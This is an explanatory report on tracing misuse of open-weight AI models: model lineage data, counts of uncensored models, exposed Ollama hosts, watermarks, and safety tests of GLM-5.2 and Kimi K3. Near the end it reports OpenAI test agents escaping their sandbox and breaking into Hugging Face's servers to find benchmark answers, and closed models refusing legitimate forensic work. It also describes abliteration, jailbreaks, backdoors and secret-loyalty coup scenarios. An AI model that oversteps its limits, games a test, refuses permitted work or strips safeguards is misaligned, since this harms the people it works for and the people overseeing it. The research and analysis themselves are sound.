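Hugging Face gives every public model a page with the name of the account that uploaded it, the date, the files and whatever else the uploader chose to add. Anyone can collect these records automatically. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, retrieved 2,556,240 of them as of 3 February 2026. An outsider would have to ask companies for a similar list of the models they keep on their own servers.

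People who upload a derivative model can name its parent in a tag, and researchers use these tags to draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models, including IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 known descendants across five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. If someone discovers that a model has a flaw or has lost its safeguards, the tree shows which known descendants may have inherited the problem.

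The trees also show that many models are built from a few. After cleaning, Wei and colleagues' map contained 685,139 models in 29,362 separate groups, and the largest group held 44% of the models. An inspector who knew a few dozen popular base models well would know something about a large share of the models on the site.

But the map covers only models whose makers named a parent. Wei and colleagues searched the tags and then several other fields, and found a usable parent for 750,495 models, or 29% of the total. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, had found parents for fewer than 30% of models a year earlier, when the site was little more than half as large. Some of the remaining models are originals with no parent, but the listing often doesn't show which.

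Many models are also poorly described. Horwitz and colleagues report that more than 60% of models had no model card, the document in which an uploader explains what a model does and how it was made. A few months later, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. But their count included cards as short as 11 characters, and half the cards had fewer than about 240 words. They also found that cards tend to become shorter and use more template text from parent to child, so a model's page is likely to contain less information the further the model is from its origin. Licences, they found, tend to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on how people may use a model do not reliably survive when somebody uploads a derivative.

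Researchers can recover some of the missing information from the files themselves. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation empty. These models come with a configuration file, a short text file that the usual software needs to load the weights. People who adapt a model tend to change this file in typical ways, such as deleting general settings and adding ones for a particular task. Ajibode and colleagues trained programs to recognise these changes and guess the missing entries. This raised the number of family lines whose methods of derivation they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788.

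These guesses concern technique rather than purpose, since a model fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) to answer customers' questions may have the same configuration file as one fine-tuned to write scams. An uploader who wanted to mislead researchers could also edit the file.

### What a download count measures

Hugging Face also publishes a download count for each model. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that the site counts any request to the address where it keeps the model's files. The count therefore includes automated software tests, bots and repeated downloads by one person. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers is counted once. The count leaves out copies that people get from other websites or from a cloud provider that has stored the weights.

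Suppose a test program downloads one model every hour, while a gang of fraudsters downloads another once and copies it to 50 computers. After 30 days, the first model has 720 downloads and the second has one.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) partly corrected for this in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, which would reduce the test program's 720 downloads to 30. They also found that outdated automatic software kept fetching old models that hardly anyone used, so some of their analyses counted only downloads from a model's first year. Hugging Face can evidently tell its users apart well enough to make such corrections, but the public sees less precise totals. Even the corrected records don't show what people did with the files.

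Download counts are not a reliable measure of private use. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and many of these models run on an ordinary home computer. But automated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models, so no one can tell from the public totals how many downloads led to a person using the model.

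### 10a Labs' count of uncensored models

A more direct way to look for misuse is to search for models whose makers advertise having removed the refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September, is the fullest such search so far and covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything from 15 accounts already known for publishing many uncensored models. This produced 17,727 candidates, which the team sorted with OpenAI's GPT-5, rejecting 30% as irrelevant. A similar search of GitHub, where programmers share code, produced 44,705 candidates. Sorting left 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model.

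| What 10a Labs found | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| Applications | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as explicitly malicious | 411 |

Compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, with some loss of precision. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, and about 1,800 copies were made from one producer's 192 originals. Most people who removed refusals did not make compressed copies, and only 24% of the 1,055 producers did both. Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool made them much easier to produce, and about 338 a month after that.

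10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The collection includes nine repositories devoted to generating malware. The other 75% were ambiguous, because a security-testing tool or a general chatbot without refusals can have honest users. These classifications reflect what programmers built and advertised, so they aren't evidence that anyone used the applications to commit a crime. Together, the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (public bookmarks on GitHub), an average of seven each. Many may therefore have hardly any users, although criminals who use them have little reason to star them publicly.

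The percentages are also uncertain, because one AI model classified everything in a single pass, nobody checked its decisions by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The search left out private repositories and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. It relied mainly on keywords, so it was likely to miss uncensored models uploaded under innocent names. It also could not find people who removed a model's refusals privately and uploaded nothing. The true supply is therefore probably larger than the count, but the share of malicious applications could be higher or lower than 25%.

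But other people can check much of this. 10a Labs counted 12,360 entries on Hugging Face, and it cites two earlier studies that used different methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models. Anyone can repeat the search on the models still online. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with the cases in its threat reports, and no outsider could count the versions of a closed model inside a company. Because the models were public, 10a Labs could measure how fast the supply was growing, identify the main distributors and work out that 38% of the repositories derived from Chinese models. These findings are the best evidence for the premise that misuse of open-weight models leaves public traces.

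However, these traces show only the supply of malicious applications. When Anthropic investigated the dating-app studio that used Claude, it could count the people the studio was deceiving. 10a Labs found 411 applications that it considered malicious but could not connect any of them with a victim.

### When somebody else runs the model

Some people use uncensored models through a company that could monitor them. 10a Labs describes one such company, Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models and explicitly offers some of them as uncensored. Venice commissioned one of these from a well-known producer, and it reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people then put 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Venice could monitor its own customers, though not the people who download those copies. But a company that sells uncensored models probably has less reason than OpenAI to look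 for misuse, unless the law requires it to check its customers' identities or behaviour.

Even a careful hosting company may not share what it learns with the model's developer. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with experts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cite earlier research which found that developers learn how people use their models only if the company deploying a model monitors its use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. The company's logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and it may have promised its business customers confidentiality.

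The public sees only usage totals. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models at many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand a monthly list of the ten most-used open models and the amount of text each had handled. From this they calculated that the share of Chinese models rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Such figures capture use that download counts miss, but they don't show what users asked for. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but chose download counts instead, because the service has a limited range of models and users and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere.

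### A scan for exposed computers

Many people run open-weight models on their own hardware with Ollama, a free program. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications it collected mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, where anyone who scans for it can find it.

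SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports one such scan. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked on it with Censys, which maps the internet. Over 293 days they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed hosts (computers that answered the scan) in 130 countries. Most of these hosts were present only some of the time, and more than a third appeared exactly once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of the observations.

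The researchers could see which models each host had and what the host could do. Almost half of the hosts advertised that their models could operate other software, so an intruder might get such a model to run code or fetch documents as well as write text. The researchers could also read the system prompt on some hosts. At least 201 hosts ran a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to disregard its safeguards.

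That is only about 0.1% of the hosts, but SentinelLABS calls it a lower bound because many hosts did not reveal their prompts. Carrier Management (2026), which carried a Reuters article on the research, reports that prompts were visible for about a quarter of the models observed, and that the researchers thought 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. This category is broader than the standard uncensored prompt and depends on the researchers' judgement. A prompt is better evidence of intent than a model's name, but the owner writes it in advance, and the researchers did not see what users then asked for.

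A harmful request may come from someone other than the host's owner. Many exposed hosts have no password, so a stranger can use them to write phishing emails at the owner's expense. If the computer is in someone's home, the stranger may also be able to make his traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. Investigators who trace the emails to that address will find the owner, who is a victim of the scheme.

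The team also tried to classify each host by the type of network it was on, such as a cloud service, a university or a home internet provider. Depending on the method, they failed for 16% or 19% of hosts. This failure rate is a poor measure of anonymity, although SentinelLABS concludes from it that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. Knowing that a computer is on a telephone company's network does not reveal whose it is, and an internet provider may be able to identify a customer whose network the researchers could not classify.

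The scan could not find anyone who kept Ollama's default setting, so a criminal who wants to keep his use of a model private doesn't have to change anything. The exposed hosts probably belong disproportionately to people who are careless or want to offer a service. Nobody knows how many private installations there are for each exposed one.

Figures from hosting services would not fill this gap, because people who run models themselves seem to choose different models from those who use hosting services. Meta's Llama was the most common family on the exposed hosts by every measure SentinelLABS used. On OpenRouter, Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The periods do not match exactly, and OpenRouter's list includes only the ten most popular models each month. Still, someone relying on that list in January 2026 would have concluded that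 hardly anyone used Llama.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Police can also try to trace misuse by working out which published model was used to write a scam email, or which one a copy found on a seized computer came from.

A watermark is a hidden mark that a developer adds to a model's output so that it can be identified later. Some watermarks are added as the model writes. The software slightly favours certain words, and anyone who knows the pattern can test a text for it. The operator of a closed model can apply such a watermark to everything its customers receive. Casper and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can switch off the software that adds it. According to Tse and colleagues, labels on pictures, sound and video can be switched off in the same way.

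Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights, as an unusual response to a particular input or as a faint pattern in the numbers. This is harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which marks meant to identify a model's text became undetectable after common modifications, including fine-tuning, merging and compression. 10a Labs counted 8,164 copies that had been compressed for reasons unrelated to watermarks, so a mark might disappear before the model reaches a misuser.

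A fingerprint is a natural property of the weights that allows researchers to recognise a model's relatives. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model remains measurably similar to its parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a method that reconstructed the family relations of more than 500 models from their weights alone. This method could help where uploaders have not named a parent. But Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. The methods also work poorly on merged models and on models trained to imitate another model's answers. People can make relatives harder to recognise by disguising a model's ancestry.

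Most fingerprinting also requires the weights of the suspicious model, which investigators do not get from a phishing email. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that needs only a model's answers and might help. But even a perfect identification of the model would not reveal who used it. If investigators established that an email came from gpt-oss-120b, their suspects would include everyone behind more than three million downloads a month, and anyone who had received a copy from one of them.

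Developers also show little sign of using these tools. Casper and colleagues found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origin in the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, ten chosen for their popularity and six because they generate images or video. Some developers may use such methods without announcing it, but outsiders cannot look for a watermark they do not know exists.

### Copies outlive the original

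Triangle104, one of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies, had published 936 of them. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that the models persist as downstream copies, though it does not say how many of the 936 are still available. Someone looking for one might find it under another account, in another format or in Ollama's own model library.

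The company concludes that taking down an original barely reduces supply, and that changes affecting the few large distributors would do more than action against producers. The count of compressed copies up to March 2026 partly supports this, because a few accounts made most of them. But much of the work is automated, so other people could probably take over from a distributor who stopped, and files that users have already downloaded would keep working.

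Whether anyone can shut down an exposed host depends on where it is. SentinelLABS found that about a third of the hosts were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can disable a machine or block its traffic. Another third were on telecommunications and residential networks, where security teams often lack the contractual or legal authority to intervene. Owners who can be identified may welcome a warning if they exposed their computers by mistake, but those who run uncensored models on purpose are likely to ignore it.

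An outsider who discovers misuse may not know whom to tell. Reuters asked Meta about developers' responsibility for abuse of their open models and how people might report it. According to Carrier Management, Meta declined to answer and pointed to its protection tools for Llama developers and its guide to responsible use.

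## Whether public inspection of a model exposes its misuse

Uploaded derivatives and exposed computers provide evidence about a model's users. Mozilla's statement and the letter of July 2026 rely more on outsiders examining the model itself. Microsoft and its co-signatories expect such examination to bring thorough testing and protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They borrow the idea from computer security.

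### Why publishing software can make it safer

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protecting. Cryptographers still follow this principle. They publish their methods and invite other people to break them, because a method that depends on secrecy stops being secure once someone reveals it.

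The programmer Eric Raymond argued in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that even a mistake that looks obscure to its author will be obvious to someone if enough people read the code.

In a 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire argued that disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers. Secrecy works well against an attacker who gets one try, as a covered pit does against the first person to walk over it. It works much less well if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Commercial software faces such attackers, since anyone can buy a copy and attack it repeatedly at home. Defenders gain from disclosure if they can use what they learn to change the defence before the next attack.

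Heartbleed shows that a serious flaw can go unreported for years even when anyone can read the code. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The faulty version came out in March 2012, but nobody reported the mistake until April 2014. The program did not check the length of a certain kind of request, so a stranger could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time, sometimes including passwords. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, and few of the companies that depended on it were reading the code.

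Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw, and OpenSSL's developers published a correction the day it was announced. But exploiting the flaw left no trace in ordinary server logs, so nobody could say who had done so in the preceding two years. Within days the Canada Revenue Agency announced that someone had used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers, and police arrested a 19-year-old student. The agency had found the theft by analysing its own systems, and nobody could have learned about it from OpenSSL's code.

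Scrutiny worked much faster with xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers. The malicious versions were only weeks old and had mostly reached test editions of Linux, and distributors withdrew them. The backdoor came from an account called Jia Tan, whose operator had spent about two years doing useful work on the project and winning its maintainer's trust. Investigators could go through everything submitted from the account, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

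### Where a model differs from a program

Kerckhoffs's principle applies poorly to published weights because a model's refusals have no key. They are part of the weights, so anyone who receives the weights can remove them. On a closed service, customers' accounts and passwords serve roughly as a key, so an operator could publish a full description of its filters and still decide who gets in. But a closed model's weights are themselves the kind of secret Kerckhoffs warned against, because the company cannot change them if someone steals them. His principle supports publishing how safeguards work and how well they do in tests, but gives little support to publishing the weights.

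Swire's question also has a different answer for model weights. Publishing them gives criminals a working tool as well as information about it, whereas a bank that publishes the design of its lock gives burglars only information.

No one can read a model the way Freund read the files of xz. Researchers who have the weights instead record the signals inside a model as it works, then alter them to see what changes. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing. Outsiders could discover how fragile these safeguards were because they had the weights. The finding also became the basis of "abliteration", now a common way of making uncensored models. People could use it immediately to remove refusals, and developers still have no dependable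 way to prevent them from doing so.

Other research of this kind is less obviously useful to criminals. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety studies that became possible when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, which was then close to the frontier. They also warn that many people often work on an open-weight model in turn, which gives a single contributor more chances to insert a backdoor. Such a backdoor would resemble the one in xz but be harder to find, because a model trained to misbehave when it receives a secret phrase may not show the half-second delay that exposed the xz backdoor. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers proved that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will find. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of network, even full access to the weights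 does not help. The second proof does not cover today's language models, but nobody has proved that inspectors can do better with those.

Finding a flaw also may not lead to a repair. A few lines of code fixed Heartbleed on any server that installed them. But a model learns to refuse from examples, and more examples can make it more likely to refuse without guaranteeing that it will.

Whether people install a fix depends partly on whom the flaw endangers. Website owners rushed to fix Heartbleed because it exposed their own customers. A model's users have the same interest in preventing agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in, say, an email so that an AI assistant reading it works for the attacker. The software analogy works well here, since outsiders can find the weakness and users will want the better version. But a model that will write ransomware mainly endangers strangers,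 who cannot choose which version a criminal runs.

Even a perfect inspection of a model would not reveal who had misused it. The researchers who found the Heartbleed bug had the same problem, since they knew exactly what an attacker could do with it but had no idea who had exploited it.

### What outside testers have found

The most thorough public test of an open-weight model's dangerous abilities is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model whose weights came out on 16 June. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They checked their installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

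One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model is given a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the possible marks, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for its Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, about level with a closed model released in February.

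Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how the testers asked. It refused most of the 30 requests they wrote with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it usually still refused when they added a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick a model out of refusing. But it never refused when they gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though the test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

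SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons). This result is closer to CAISI's finding about exploit development than to its finding about openly malicious requests, and the wording of the tasks may explain the difference. A criminal can choose his wording too, so the more permissive result is probably the better guide to how the model would respond to him.

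SaferAI tested the model through an API, so it did not need the weights. But a closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI avoided this problem by measuring the abilities of American models on non-public versions with the filters switched off. Without such access, outsiders may learn that a closed model's safeguards are good but not what the model could do for its owner or for someone who got past them.

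The third test concerned Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before the promised release of its weights. The British and American institutes do not explain how they got access to the model, but they write that its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, so small differences between such scores mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, taking over the target and running arbitrary code, which the best models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

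The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows that a model can attack a small, badly protected company once it is inside the network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

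Most of what these testers discovered did not require downloadable weights.

| Test | How the testers reached the model | What published weights added |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Download, run on its own servers | Independence from Z.ai's service |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Not stated; before the planned release of the weights | Nothing, since they were not yet public |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | API | Nothing essential |
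| Tech Against Terrorism on abliterated models | Modified weights | The whole test |

The last row refers to a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism that measures how far models will help terrorists. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that the major closed and open-weight models did poorly in the benchmark's first trial, and that abliterated models had almost no safeguards. Nobody could run that comparison on a model without published weights. CAISI could have removed GLM-5.2's refusals but tested the model with them intact, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

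Open weights also let people test a model independently of its provider. CAISI warns that tests through an API may give different results from tests on the weights, especially on safeguards, because the company running the service can add its own filters. A tester with the weights can examine the same model a criminal with the weights would have. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers cannot alter or retire a published model, so other people can repeat a test on the same model years later. Some of the institute's research on how models work internally also requires weights.

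But outsiders can find weak safeguards in closed models too. According to The Next Web, the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fewer people can inspect a model than Raymond's phrase suggests. CAISI needed some of Nvidia's most powerful chips to run GLM-5.2. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network with this model costs about $46, and it normally makes ten. Universities and security companies can afford that, but few private individuals have the skill to design such tests. Still, several groups examined GLM-5.2 and largely agreed. UK AISI found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and its wider comparison put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*,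 by the private security laboratory Irregular, placed the model in a similar range but found it less reliable. These tests would probably have exposed a false claim by Z.ai about the model's hacking ability.

Publishing such findings does not seem to ensure that the next version has effective safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. CAISI had published its findings about GLM-5.2's safeguards four weeks earlier. After GLM-5.3's release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. The same techniques did not work on Claude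 models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with CAISI's findings about the earlier model.

A month later Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen so far from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Public testing had exposed weak safeguards in July, and a more capable model also had them two months later. None of the testers reported finding anyone misusing either model.

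### Learning to recognise what a model makes

Defenders of open weights have a better answer to this than the software analogy. A bank's security team that has a model's weights can use the model to write 100,000 phishing emails and train a filter on them. A closed model would refuse to write the emails, or its operator might ban the team. The team can also try the settings and modifications that a criminal might use on the open model. If the filter detects the criminal's emails, inspecting the model has helped expose its misuse without access to the criminal's computer.

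This is more useful if a detector built from one model also works on others, since the bank doesn't know which model the criminal chose. The evidence from images is mixed. In 2020 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a detector on pictures from a single generator, ProGAN, and found that it also recognised pictures from most other generators they tried, nearly all of which were built on similar principles. In 2023 Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues showed that detectors of this type failed on diffusion models, the newer technology behind most image generators of the time, and tended to accept their pictures as real. Ojha's team improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators by about 26 percentage points by using descriptions of each picture from CLIP, an open-weight OpenAI model that nobody had trained to spot fakes.

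For text, the best evidence in favour is Binoculars, a 2024 method from Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues that lets outsiders use open-weight models to detect the output of a closed one. It uses two related models. One measures how surprising a text is, and the method compares this with how surprising the other model's predictions would be. Human writing tends to be more surprising than that baseline. In the team's tests, Binoculars recognised more than 90% of ChatGPT texts and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000, although it had not been trained on any ChatGPT output.

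Detectors do worse when somebody tries to evade them. In 2024, Liam Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 models. The detectors often failed when the researchers reworded a text or changed how the model chose its words, and they also made errors on text from unfamiliar models. Someone who runs their own model can change how it chooses words, and can download the public detectors to check emails before sending them. All these experiments predate the models of 2026, so the detectors' success rates may not hold today.

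Even a detector that still worked would only identify AI-written text, most of which is now harmless. If a company received 1,000,000 emails, 300,000 of them written with AI, 1,000 of those might be scams. A detector as good as Binoculars was in its authors' tests would flag about 270,000 of the AI-written emails and 70 of the human ones, but only 900 of the flagged emails, or one in 300, would be scams. The bank's filter should do better because it learns to recognise scams as well as AI writing. But a scam looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the filter may depend more on old examples of fraud than on the model's weights.

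Malware gives investigators more evidence, because they can run it and compare it with code that a known model produces. They may recognise the tool or the method. To identify the attacker, they still need the same kinds of clues as before AI, such as payment records, a rented server or a mistake by the attacker.

Defenders can also use a model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them, which reduces the harm from misuse but does not expose it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Companies can also equip defenders without publishing a model's weights. Fasano and colleagues write that selected defenders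 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic kept private. That approach depends on the company choosing the right defenders in advance, and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model after the safeguards on closed ones hindered its investigators.

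## What goes unseen when capability stays in private hands

The break-in that Hugging Face's staff were investigating had come from inside OpenAI, and for several days neither company knew it. OpenAI's models had got out of a test without anyone there ordering an attack, so this was an accident, not misuse. The July letter's signatories treat accidents and misuse together, but the chance of discovery depends a good deal on who is responsible. Leaders can order their staff to keep misuse secret, while a dishonest employee has to hide it from colleagues as well as from the public. After an accident, the company itself may not know that anything has happened.

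### Leaders who control a system

Leaders could do the most damage by misusing AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. Anyone who wants to take over a country illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. If AI systems can do that work, the people who control the systems, who might be a head of state, a group of generals or the management of an AI company, no longer need that cooperation.

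Davidson and colleagues worry about three developments. Leaders might replace their staff with AI that obeys only them. They might also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the ministries or armies that bought it but obeys someone else at a decisive moment. If such a system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people might keep exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's and use it for strategy, weapons development or hacking.

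All this depends on abilities that AI may not have for some time. The plotters would also have to get far ahead of rival companies and governments, which would have strong AI of their own. Nobody has documented an attempt, but that is only weak evidence against the argument, because people planning a coup would hide it.

Publishing weights would reduce the danger from exclusive access, though less than one might expect. If a company has the hardware to run 1,000,000 copies of a model and a university can run 100, the company has 10,000 times as many AI workers even though both have the same weights. Outsiders could also search published weights for a secret loyalty, but because of the proof by Goldwasser and her colleagues, they would have little reason to trust a search that finds nothing. The company could also publish a version without a secret loyalty while running a disloyal one itself.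 Davidson and colleagues recommend three measures that a company could take without publishing weights: sharing the strongest systems among several independent institutions, auditing them for secret loyalties, and telling outsiders what the systems can do and how their developers use them.

Other writers worry about less dramatic uses of control. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects to a few companies deciding who may work on advanced AI. He cites a policy that let Anthropic silently degrade Claude's answers when a customer seemed to be training a competing system. A customer who got a bad answer could not have told whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. An earlier essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute, calls centralised control a systemic risk that openness can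 reduce. Both arguments are mainly about who holds power, so if they are right, they justify open weights even if nobody learns anything from the weights about how companies behave.

### Staff and intruders

An employee can misuse a system without the approval of the company's leaders. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. A slight change to Grok's answers on a single subject might have gone unnoticed for months. Published weights would not have revealed the change, because a system prompt is not part of the weights. xAI responded by publishing its prompts.

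Sometimes a company detects an intrusion and does not disclose it publicly. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. It considered the hacker a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and no customer data was involved. Outsiders learned of the breach in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. This is a clear example of what the letter's signatories describe, though in this case the company itself had seen the failure.

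The public again depends on what the company notices and chooses to publish about accidents during internal testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited number of its staff had used for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI suspended access to the model. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its security staff were discovering that other models had broken into Hugging Face.

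### How the break-in happened

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. It runs the test with the usual safeguards reduced to find out what a model can do, not just what it will agree to do. The test computers are supposed to be cut off from the internet. In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a research model that it used only internally and never intended to release. Many copies of each model worked as agents on separate tasks.

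The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have material from the test, and broke in to look for it. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July in its August technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. The research model did most of this.

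Hugging Face's AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company's staff removed the attacker, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack through many thousands of small actions. The company did not know which model the attacking system had used. It thought the model might have been a closed one that someone had tricked out of its safeguards, or an open-weight one without any. Both guesses were wrong, and the company had not considered that a developer might be running its own models with the safeguards deliberately reduced.

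### The analysis that closed models refused

Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, and they first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The work involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the company's longer account, that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they had refused much of the work.

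The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so they didn't have to send any stolen credentials or data about the attack to another company. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would normally have taken days.

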